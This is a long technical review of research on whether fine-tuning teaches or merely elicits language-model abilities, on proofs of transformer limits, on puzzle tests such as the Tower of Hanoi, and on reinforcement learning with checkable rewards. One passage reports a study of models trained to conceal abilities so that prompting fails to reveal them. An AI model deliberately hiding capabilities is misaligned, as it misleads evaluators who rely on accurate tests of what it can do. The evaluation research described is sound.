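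The subtraction makes sense if one imagines Alice sending Bob the labels for a set of complaints. Both have the complaints and identical copies of the untrained model, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them one at a time, using a code that gives shorter codewords to labels the model gives higher probability, and after each label they both train their copies on it. In the toy case she sends 5 bits. Two of these would be needed even with the finished model. The other 3 are information now stored in Bob's weights, where it will help with complaints that neither of them has seen.

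Another model might also start at 3 bits and finish at 0.5, but use 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 bits along the way. Its total would be 9 bits and its excess 7. Tests before and after training would give the same results for both models, but the second would have absorbed more than twice as much from the data, a difference Donoway and colleagues want to capture.

They acknowledge that a training procedure that changes the weights very little at each step would also make the first model accumulate more bits during training. Part of the second model's 7 bits could therefore reflect the procedure and not the ability, so EDL values are comparable only if the training method stays fixed. The definition also covers only supervised fine-tuning so far, and it measures improvements in prediction, not how the model achieves them.

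One of Donoway and colleagues' explanations is wrong. They argue that a single yes-or-no label can settle a choice between many rules and so give the learner more than 1 bit on average. If only one of eight rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" does rule out the other seven and gives 3 bits. But that "yes" has a probability of only 1/8, and the far more common "no" gives very little, so the average cannot exceed 1 bit. This error doesn't affect their definition or measurements. The 1-bit limit does mean that when one short example unlocks a skill, the model must already have strongly favoured the right rule, or the answer must have been longer than a yes or no.

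### Elicitation and teaching in experiments

*Bits That Count*, the experimental companion, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The experiments, which Donoway and colleagues summarise, used models with between 1 and 14 billion weights from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, along with TinyStories-1B. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to draw out a large part of the model's best achievable performance.

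The two also developed differently as the researchers added data. In elicitation, the excess per token of training labels fell from the start, because each further example had less to add. In teaching, it rose before it fell. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model. Suppose a filing system has K separate rules, the model learns each from one example, and knowing the rule for a complaint saves Δ bits. After n examples the expected excess per example is

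(KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

With 100 rules, this comes to about 0.09Δ after 20 examples, peaks at 0.30Δ after 179, and falls to 0.10Δ after 1,000. At first, most new complaints involve rules the model has not seen, so its training examples help little on the test. Later, most examples repeat rules it has already learned. If the model had learned the rules before fine-tuning and only had to learn that this office used them, the figure would fall without first rising.

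The researchers ran two checks that make the interpretation more convincing. In one, they shuffled the labels, and the excess dropped to nearly zero. A network can memorise shuffled labels, so this shows that EDL does not simply measure how hard the model was trained. In the other, they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator signs, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The amount fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. This is stronger evidence than sorting existing tasks into two groups, because the researchers knew what the model had already learned.

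They also compared full fine-tuning with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. Adapters began to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trainable weight in elicitation, and above 1 bit in teaching. The teaching threshold is of the same order as Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits of stored facts per weight. Donoway and colleagues have no theory yet for why the thresholds lie where they do, but developers can still use them for rough planning. If a task needs a million bits of new structure, an adapter with ten thousand weights is too small.

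When EDL is applied to the reversal curse, the result depends on what the test contains. A model that has learned facts from description to name will show a sizeable excess if all the test questions run in that direction. If half of them run from name to description, the rule it learned helps on only half the test, and the average gain is half as large. If all of them do, EDL shows no gain. Someone therefore has to decide which questions matter before it is possible to say how much the model learned.

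### A definition by what the model can reach

For Li and Liu, training creates an ability only if it enlarges the model's accessible support, the set of behaviours within its practical reach. How large that set is depends on the budget. If a right answer has probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each attempt has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100 attempts and a more than 99 per cent chance in 5,000. The same training would therefore count as creation if a researcher can run only 100 attempts, but as elicitation if they can run 5,000. Li and Liu accept this. They offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea, with no single agreed way to estimate it, and ask anyone claiming a new ability to describe the mechanism behind it.

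They compare the possibilities to a landscape. Much instruction following, formatting and style lies in what they call basins, where the base model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling and training only makes it more consistent. InstructGPT's better-behaved responses and most of LIMA's results probably belong here. Other behaviours lie in the tails and appear only after many attempts. Training can make these common, and the jump in test scores may be mistaken for a new ability.

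Behaviours behind a barrier need a chain of unlikely steps. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. Sampling whole proofs would take about ten billion attempts for each success. If a checker can recognise and save each correct step, the model needs only about ten attempts per step, or a hundred in total. Li and Liu count this as discovery, because the search has changed which results the model can reach. Other behaviours are so unlikely that they never appear in the examples or the model's attempts, so fine-tuning can't teach them, though better pre-training or new data might make them reachable.

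### Where the definitions disagree

The two definitions agree about Gekhman and colleagues' unknown facts. The model never produced these facts in repeated sampling, so they were outside its reach, and the training data had to supply them. In other cases, the definitions can disagree in either direction.

Fine-tuning a model to sort complaints into five categories can count as teaching by one definition and elicitation by the other. Li and Liu's criterion, applied to one complaint at a time, can only class it as elicitation, because the model could already reach any category by a lucky guess. But if the model had to learn the office's private filing rules from thousands of examples, EDL would be large and would rise in the way typical of teaching, which is the more sensible answer here. Li and Liu's criterion would class the same fine-tuning as creation if sorting 100 complaints correctly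 in a row were treated as a single behaviour, since the chance of guessing them all is about 1 in 10⁷⁰. Its verdict therefore depends on how many complaints are counted as one behaviour.

The two definitions disagree in the opposite direction when an ability is present but locked. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) trained models to conceal abilities known to be there, then tested methods for bringing them out. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning worked. If the budget allows only prompting and sampling, the hidden skill would count as out of reach and fine-tuning would count as having created it, which is plainly wrong. EDL would probably be small, because the weights already held the skill, although the paper did not measure it. Li and Liu could reply that their budget includes some optimisation as well as sampling, so a short round of fine-tuning would be one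 way to reach a behaviour. They would then have to say how short, and a natural way to do so is to count the bits it may absorb, which would make the two definitions nearly the same.

EDL can also mislead. The small Qwen models in *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* became better at predicting reasoning traces without solving more problems. An EDL calculated over the full traces could be well above zero because the models had learned how such traces usually sound. For this reason, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. Crowd workers similarly mistook style for ability when they compared imitations of ChatGPT with the original.

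The locked models matter most to someone testing what a model can do. Gwern objected in 2020 that another prompt might always succeed where the last one failed. Hofstätter and colleagues' coding model had an ability that none of their prompts brought out, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever the tester has access to the weights. If a model still fails after a modest amount of training on good examples, the critic has a much better case that the model lacked the ability.

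## Proofs and tests of fixed limits, 2020–2025

A failure that persists after fine-tuning may still disappear a year later, with a larger model or better data. Some critics have therefore looked for limits that would apply to all later models. A few tried to prove such limits mathematically, and others built puzzles that a tester can make harder one step at a time.

### Rules without a pattern

The claim that a language model can learn any task from examples is false if taken literally. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the answer is yes or no for each of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 bits (0s and 1s). Each answer is independent of the others, so a learner who has seen 1,000 of them can only guess the rest, and will get about 50.05 per cent of all the answers right. This holds for people as well as machines, and for every method of training.

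At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per weight, a small network of about half a million weights could store the whole table for such a rule, and could learn it if someone supplied every entry. But it could not generalise, because the entries it has seen contain no information about the rest.

Parity, the question of whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s, also has 1,048,576 answers for 20-bit strings, but a one-sentence rule determines them all. If only some positions count towards the total, a learner who knows this can identify them from 20 examples, each with a single 1 in a different position. The serious dispute is about tasks like this one, which have a structure to find.

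### What one pass can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token of the input and updates these lists in a fixed sequence of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes the result. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32 layers. Each run through the layers, called a pass, produces one token and uses the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

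Early theoretical work had shown that transformers could compute anything a computer can, but only if the numbers inside them had infinite precision. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, assumed more realistically that the number of bits in each number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For a million tokens, that means about 20 bits, or a small multiple of 20, which is enough to identify any position in the input but far too little to store the whole input.

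Their proof translates the transformer into a circuit of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its input bits are 1. Circuits of such gates can add up a list of numbers in a few stages, however long the list is, and adding is most of what attention does. Each layer therefore becomes a piece of circuit with a fixed depth. The number of layers is also fixed, so a longer input makes the whole circuit wider but not deeper. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve.

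A separate circuit for every input length could in principle solve problems that no algorithm can, so Merrill and Sabharwal also had to show that one small program can write out all the circuits. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that the program does this by working out what each node of the network computes and which nodes are connected.

Working out the final order of five cups after a series of two-cup swaps is an example of simulating a finite-state machine. Such a machine has a fixed number of states (here the 120 possible orders) and moves from one to another with each symbol it reads (here a swap). A one-pass transformer cannot simulate all such machines at every input length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most complexity theorists believe the two differ, but nobody has proved it. Under similar conjectures,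 one pass is also not enough to solve systems of linear equations or to tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

The theorem limits what a model can represent, so no amount of training can overcome it. However, it concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and a model might follow twenty swaps without difficulty. Greater precision would not remove the limit, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the bound to far more digits than anyone could use in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any design that is equally easy to run in parallel would have similar limits. This would be a serious weakness of scaling, since running in parallel makes training on trillions of tokens affordable, but the proof does not cover it.

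The formal model also leaves out a transformer that reads its own output, which is how chatbots normally work.

### How written steps enlarge the limit

If the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each new line depends only on the line before it and one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) works out how much such writing adds for an input of length n:

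| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ only |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not one-way route-finding |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

To prove that writing helps, they show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Every token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Before the next step, the transformer has to know which cell the machine has reached and what that cell contains. It finds the cell by adding up all the earlier moves, then looks back for the last token that wrote there. Attention produces averages, so the sums from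 different points in the text come divided by different numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal devised a rescaling that makes two equal positions match whatever the divisor. In their notation,

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

which means that a transformer with t(n) written steps can solve anything a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that a transformer with no bound on its written steps can simulate any Turing machine at all.

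These results establish that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but not that training finds them. The number of steps can also be impractical. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for one-way route-finding needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the input's length, so a street plan of 1,000 tokens could require about a million tokens of working. They doubt that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would be feasible in general.

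By 2023, theorists had shown that there is a fixed limit to what a language model can compute in a single pass, and that writing out its reasoning removes this limit. Critics who cite the limit against models that write out their reasoning are therefore misapplying it.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is in TC⁰ because threshold gates can count the 1s. Yet researchers repeatedly found that transformers struggled to learn it, and that those which managed short strings failed on longer ones. Older recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a running memory, learned it easily.

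In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that a simplified transformer, in which attention picks out a single position, cannot compute parity at every length. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), this seemed to offer some explanation of why transformers have difficulty with parity. But in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak set the weights of a more realistic transformer by hand so that it does compute parity. They found that ordinary training did not produce those weights.

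Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, accounted for the difference between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. They used a quantity called average sensitivity:

as(f) = the average, over all strings of length n, of the number of bits whose flip changes the answer

For parity this is n, since flipping any bit changes the answer. For the rule "repeat the first bit" it is 1. For majority, where the answer is whether more than half the bits are 1, it grows roughly in proportion to the square root of n. With 20 bits, the three values are 20, 1 and about 3.5.

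When attention averages evenly over 1,000 positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about a thousandth, but for parity that change has to reverse the answer. A transformer can magnify small differences through layer normalisation, which divides a position's numbers by their spread and so enlarges them enormously when the spread is close to zero. The trouble is that a network relying on this is also extremely sensitive to its own weights. Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the average squared change in the output when every weight moves by a tiny random amount. They prove that for very long inputs

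sharpness ≥ as(f)/(2n) − (a small term)

provided that the network is more than twelve times as wide as it is deep, which LLaMA 7B easily satisfies. For parity the fraction is n/(2n), or one half, however tiny the change in the weights. For the first-bit rule it is 1/(2n), which vanishes as the input grows, and for majority it vanishes too.

The right weights for parity are therefore an isolated point surrounded by wrong ones. Hahn and Rofin argue that such a point is hard to reach because training adjusts weights gradually. A network with weights very near it may do well on short strings but fail on long ones. The theorem helps explain why transformers can represent parity but have trouble learning it and extending it to longer inputs.

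Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starting points for each length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for the other rules. Some transformers did learn parity. In the 39 successful runs that Hahn and Rofin collected at 25 bits, sharpness rose sharply just as the error fell to zero. They discarded the runs that failed, so the results don't show how often training succeeds.

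They also tried random rules on 10 bits, a small version of the coin-toss table, and showed the network 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 answers. The network filled in the rest using a rule less sensitive than the true one. This tendency is harmless or even useful when similar inputs usually have the same answer. For example, changing one word in a complaint seldom changes its category.

The difficulty disappears when the model writes out its intermediate steps. For the string 1011, it can write the running parity 1, 1, 0, 1, where each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit. The sensitivity of each step then stays constant, and in the experiments sharpness was still low at a length of about 300. The improvement does not come from added depth, because one pass is already deep enough to compute parity.

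The theorem covers transformers that read the whole input in both directions, whereas chatbots read from left to right. It also describes the loss landscape, not how training moves through it. The theorem is consistent with Gwern's finding that GPT-3 stayed at 50:50 on parity, but GPT-3 was never trained specifically on the task, so it would be wrong to treat the theorem as the explanation.

### The argument that human-like AI is intractable

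In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They concluded that any AI built in the short run is at best a decoy.

The proof concerns learning from data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out its formal version. An engineer can draw as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation s and something a person did in it. She must find a program A, no longer than K, that behaves acceptably more often than chance:

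Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of acceptable ones in situation s, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as the situations get longer, though not too fast. With five complaint categories and one right answer, she would only have to do slightly better than 20 per cent. The result looks stronger because she supposedly cannot meet even this very low standard for human-like behaviour.

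The argument then uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given examples of a yes-or-no rule, the task is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. On standard assumptions, no efficient method can always decide correctly. If the engineer had an efficient learning method that always worked, she could run it on the examples and test the program it produced. A program that beat chance would point to the first case, and one that did not would point to the second. She could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so on those assumptions she cannot have such a method.

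Guerzhoy objects that the argument begins with pairs of human situations and behaviours, but the proof uses examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess. An engineer might therefore have a method that works on human behaviour but fails on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then the contradiction would not arise.

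He also points out that the mathematics of the proof would not change if human behaviour were replaced with photographs from the image collection ImageNet. The proof would then show that nobody can train a network to classify those photographs, which researchers did in 2012. It would also show that nobody can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

Guerzhoy questions one possible defence of the proof, that human behaviour includes the hard cases because people can carry out any algorithm. He doubts that they can do so in their heads. When they use pen and paper, they leave intermediate steps, which may make learning easier if the data include them. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher, the task becomes impossible for an uninteresting reason. He adds that every learning method favours some patterns over others, and if those patterns match human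 behaviour well, the problem could be much easier than the worst case. He doesn't claim to have shown that they do.

Guerzhoy is right about the headline claim, but the remaining result is still a limit on learning, and a stronger one than the coin-toss table provides. The table has no short description, whereas in the first case of Perfect-vs-Chance a short program for the rule exists, yet no efficient learner can be sure of finding something as good. On the usual assumptions, then, a language model cannot efficiently learn every task that has a pattern. The theorem does not bear on whether a model can learn the tasks people actually do.

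### Multiplication and altered school problems

The proofs mostly concern ideal weights or inputs of unlimited length. What models do with problems of ordinary size is a matter for experiment.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on three tasks that break down into many small steps: multiplying numbers with several digits, solving Einstein's puzzle by working out from clues who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two that are next to each other. They tried most of the teaching methods available at the time: prompts with and without solved examples, fine-tuning on questions and answers, and both prompting and fine-tuning with the working written out. GPT-4's performance got worse as the chain of dependent steps in a problem got longer.

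Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products, plus additions and carries. That is 9 products for three-digit numbers and 25 for five-digit ones. Small errors in single steps build up, as they do with the carries in long additions. Dziri and colleagues worked out mathematically how this happens, both along a chain of steps and across parallel steps. They also looked for answers that models could get from surface patterns. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can often get it right without being able to multiply.

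Multiplication is inside TC⁰, so the theorem about fixed depth does not explain these failures. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that the sensitivity of multiplication grows with the length of the numbers, as it does for parity. The failures therefore seem to reflect difficulty in learning the task more than an inability to represent it.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) returned to the task of picking numbers from a list and put the full algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still fell as the list grew, following the curve expected if small random errors were accumulating. Checking its steps or running a program can help a model that knows the method but makes slips, but a model that doesn't know the method needs a different remedy.

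*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested generalisation more directly by changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and, in some versions, adding an irrelevant remark. Accuracy fell. Gwern's objection to the grape-juice story could also be raised against the added remarks, since details in school problems usually matter and a pupil might try to use them too. Changing the numbers is a fairer test, because somebody who can work out the cost of 6 pencils should be able to work out the cost of 7. A model whose score drops was probably relying partly on problems it had seen.

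### The Tower of Hanoi and *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed Apple study of June 2025, shares four authors with *GSM-Symbolic*. It tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) preferred puzzles to published mathematics tests, partly because models may have seen the tests in training. They could also make a puzzle harder without changing its rules, and have a program check every move.

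In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top. The number of moves M(n) therefore follows

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2ⁿ − 1. At roughly 10 tokens per move, the answers get long quickly:

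| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap places along a line; Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks; and River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is present. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. They took 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens for each answer. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini.

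On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a size that differed between models, accuracy fell to zero with or without reasoning. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were mostly well below their output limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same sizes as before. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

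*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiment's design had caused the collapse. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can list the moves for 12 or perhaps 13 disks. The list for 15 is five times too long, so a failure there is not evidence about reasoning. Lawsen also noticed that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the checking program had marked models wrong on impossible puzzles.

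Both points were correct, and in a revised version Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But neither point explains the main result. Models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, where listing the moves takes about 2,550 tokens, and they mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs up, although three pairs take only 11 moves. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models were choosing to cut their answers short. At least one user had seen a model write that it would stop to avoid a long answer, which is some evidence for this. However, the revised paper reports that with 8 disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and stopping early would explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move.

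Accumulating slips are a better explanation of the collapse, but only if they become more frequent as the puzzle grows, perhaps because there is more to keep track of. Shojaee and colleagues describe Claude's accuracy with 5 disks as "near-perfect". If that means 95 per cent and each move is equally likely to go wrong at any size, Claude should still solve about 66 per cent of puzzles with 8 disks. The model's familiarity with a puzzle may also matter. Claude could do 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi but not 11 of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues think it had probably seen fewer large River Crossing puzzles in training, but this is a guess, because they had no access to the training data.

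Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens. There were too few trials for firm figures, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory. Still, somebody who needed the 32,767 moves would ask for a program rather than have the model write them all out. The test therefore covers a practical use that the Apple study left out, but it leaves open whether a model can carry out a long procedure in text, which the Apple study was designed to test.

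### Comparable tests in 2026, with and without tools

To rule out memorised solutions, *A model of errors in transformers* gave models a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle with shuffled labels, so that disk 7 might be smaller than disk 2, and asked for only the first part of the solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves increased, as in the Apple study, and the pattern again fitted an accumulation of small errors. *LEAD* (2026) has models write the resulting position after every move, which distinguishes a badly chosen move from a good one whose result the model recorded wrongly. The Apple study's overall accuracy scores combined both kinds of mistake.

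Newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. It reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply once the solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the position. These two models can handle 400,000 and 1,048,576 tokens of text at once (their context windows), so a lack of room for the text is a less likely explanation than it was in 2025, at least for puzzles of moderate size.

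Tools make a large difference to accuracy. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested frontier models on circuits, some much deeper than others. On the deep circuits, accuracy without tools was 1 per cent. When the models could write and run code, it was 88 per cent (44 out of 50), even with unfinished answers counted as wrong. Bie and colleagues had found the same contrast with long additions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly all of them right once it could run a program.

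None of these successes contradicts a proof. The theorem about one pass does not cover a model that writes out its steps or hands the calculation to an ordinary computer. Hahn and Rofin's theorem allows for success on short strings and with written working. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem rules out a learner that works on every source of examples, so success on any particular source cannot refute it. The results do contradict a common practical reading of the proofs, that systems built on language models cannot carry out long exact procedures, because they often can when they have a tool. The puzzle and addition results still support the critics where models work without tools, but the length at which a model starts to fail varies from model to model, so it is not a fixed limit in the sense of the theorems.

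Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools on purpose, comparing them to software that does a student's integrals in an exam meant to test understanding. That is reasonable for studying what the model does by itself, but it would be odd to judge a system used in an office without the tools it normally has. Their better point is that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data. They think tests with tools are more informative when nobody has published the program and the model has to work out its own method.

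## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, 2024–2026

The reasoning models that Apple's researchers tested on the Tower of Hanoi had learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The method became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Unlike a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, a model rewarded for correct results seemed as if it might find solutions that nobody had written down, as programs that learned Go by trial and error had done. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that language models were widely believed to be able to keep improving themselves in the same way, but their own experiments made them doubt it.

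### The training loop

The developer needs a stock of problems whose results a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming exercises with tests. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, say 16, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, the developer then works out an "advantage" for each attempt:

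advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training slightly raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and slightly lowers it for attempts with a negative one. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. The process is then repeated on other problems, hundreds or thousands of times.

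The marking program checks only the result. A successful attempt may include a mistake that the model later corrected, and training reinforces that mistake as much as every other step. Training favors helpful steps only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the successful ones.

### When every attempt fails

If all 16 attempts fail, the average reward and every advantage are 0, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call such a set of attempts a zero-advantage group and point out that this happens on exactly the problems from which the model has most to learn.

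Suppose a solution needs six choices, and the model makes each one correctly one time in ten. A whole attempt then succeeds one time in a million, and the chance that a group of 16 contains a success is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁶ ≈ 0.000016

or 0.0016 per cent. The developer would have to run about 62,500 groups on this one problem, on average, to see a single success.

The model can still get past this if it learns the same choices from other problems. If easier problems raise its success at each choice from one in ten to one in two, an attempt at the hard problem succeeds one time in 64, and 22 per cent of groups contain a success. Without the easier problems, a hint that supplies the first three choices raises the share of groups with a success a thousandfold, to 1.6 per cent. So whether training stalls depends heavily on which other problems are in the collection and how much they have in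 common with the hard one.

There is also a theoretical result about the cost of discovery. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, cite a proof by Foster and colleagues that the number of samples needed to get close to the best possible model grows at least in proportion to

min{C, exp(R/β)}

C is the largest factor by which training has to multiply the probability of any output, R is the highest possible reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. To make a one-in-a-million solution almost certain, C has to be about a million. If β is 0.05 and R is 1, the other term, e^(R/β), is about 485 million, so the bound is around a million samples. Yuan and Xie conclude that training is efficient only where the base model already succeeds reasonably often. Like most bounds of this kind, though,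 theirs concerns the hardest cases in a class, and it does not rule out faster training when the model can learn the same choices from easier problems.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over the problems when reported for a whole test. Researchers use it to tell whether training has made new problems solvable or only made the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

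Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each 2 per cent of the time. After training, the model solves one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is better for anyone who takes the first answer, because that answer is more than twenty times as likely to be right. But it can solve only one of the two problems, while the base model can solve both.

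Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, mostly using versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the largest base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In another experiment, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while pass@256 fell. They concluded that current training of this kind makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems they can solve.

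A model with hundreds of attempts can be right by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would score about 23 per cent at k = 256. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they examined from GSM8K, a collection of school problems, and for 5 of the 6 from AIME. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

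They have less evidence for their further claim that the base model already contains all the trained model's lines of reasoning. Part of that evidence is the high probability the base model gives to the trained model's answers, which they measured on only two problems. A fall in pass@256 also does not prove that training has destroyed an ability. A solution whose probability drops from 2 per cent to 0.01 per cent will usually be missing from 256 attempts, but might reappear with more attempts or a little more training.

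*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the main finding on a small scale. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before training, when it always chose the most probable token, and right afterwards. With random sampling, the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But it was right 23.5 per cent of the time on a single attempt, so this result provides little evidence about much harder problems. The paper also reports that short training mostly improves formatting, while longer training adds a modest gain in reasoning.

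### Longer training and help from a teacher

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that such experiments stop too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, whereas one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had been trained for 832. Their training set had about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. They also periodically reset the reference point for the drift penalty so that the model could keep changing. The trained model reliably solved some puzzles that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. On some mathematics tests, however, they too found that the range of solvable problems stayed the same or shrank. The gains were clearest on puzzles where the original model was weak, as one would expect if it had already seen plenty of mathematics.

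Cai and colleagues addressed the groups in which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They picked ten of each kind, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

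Of 538 cases in which one of the original models had failed a problem 256 times, the retrained model solved 226. The total number of failures only fell to 350, so the retrained models must also have failed in 38 cases that the originals could solve. Because the training included the teacher's solutions, the gain contradicts Yue and colleagues less than the paper's title suggests. They had already found that copying a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every k. Cai and colleagues add the finding that twenty well-chosen problems a round can be enough help.

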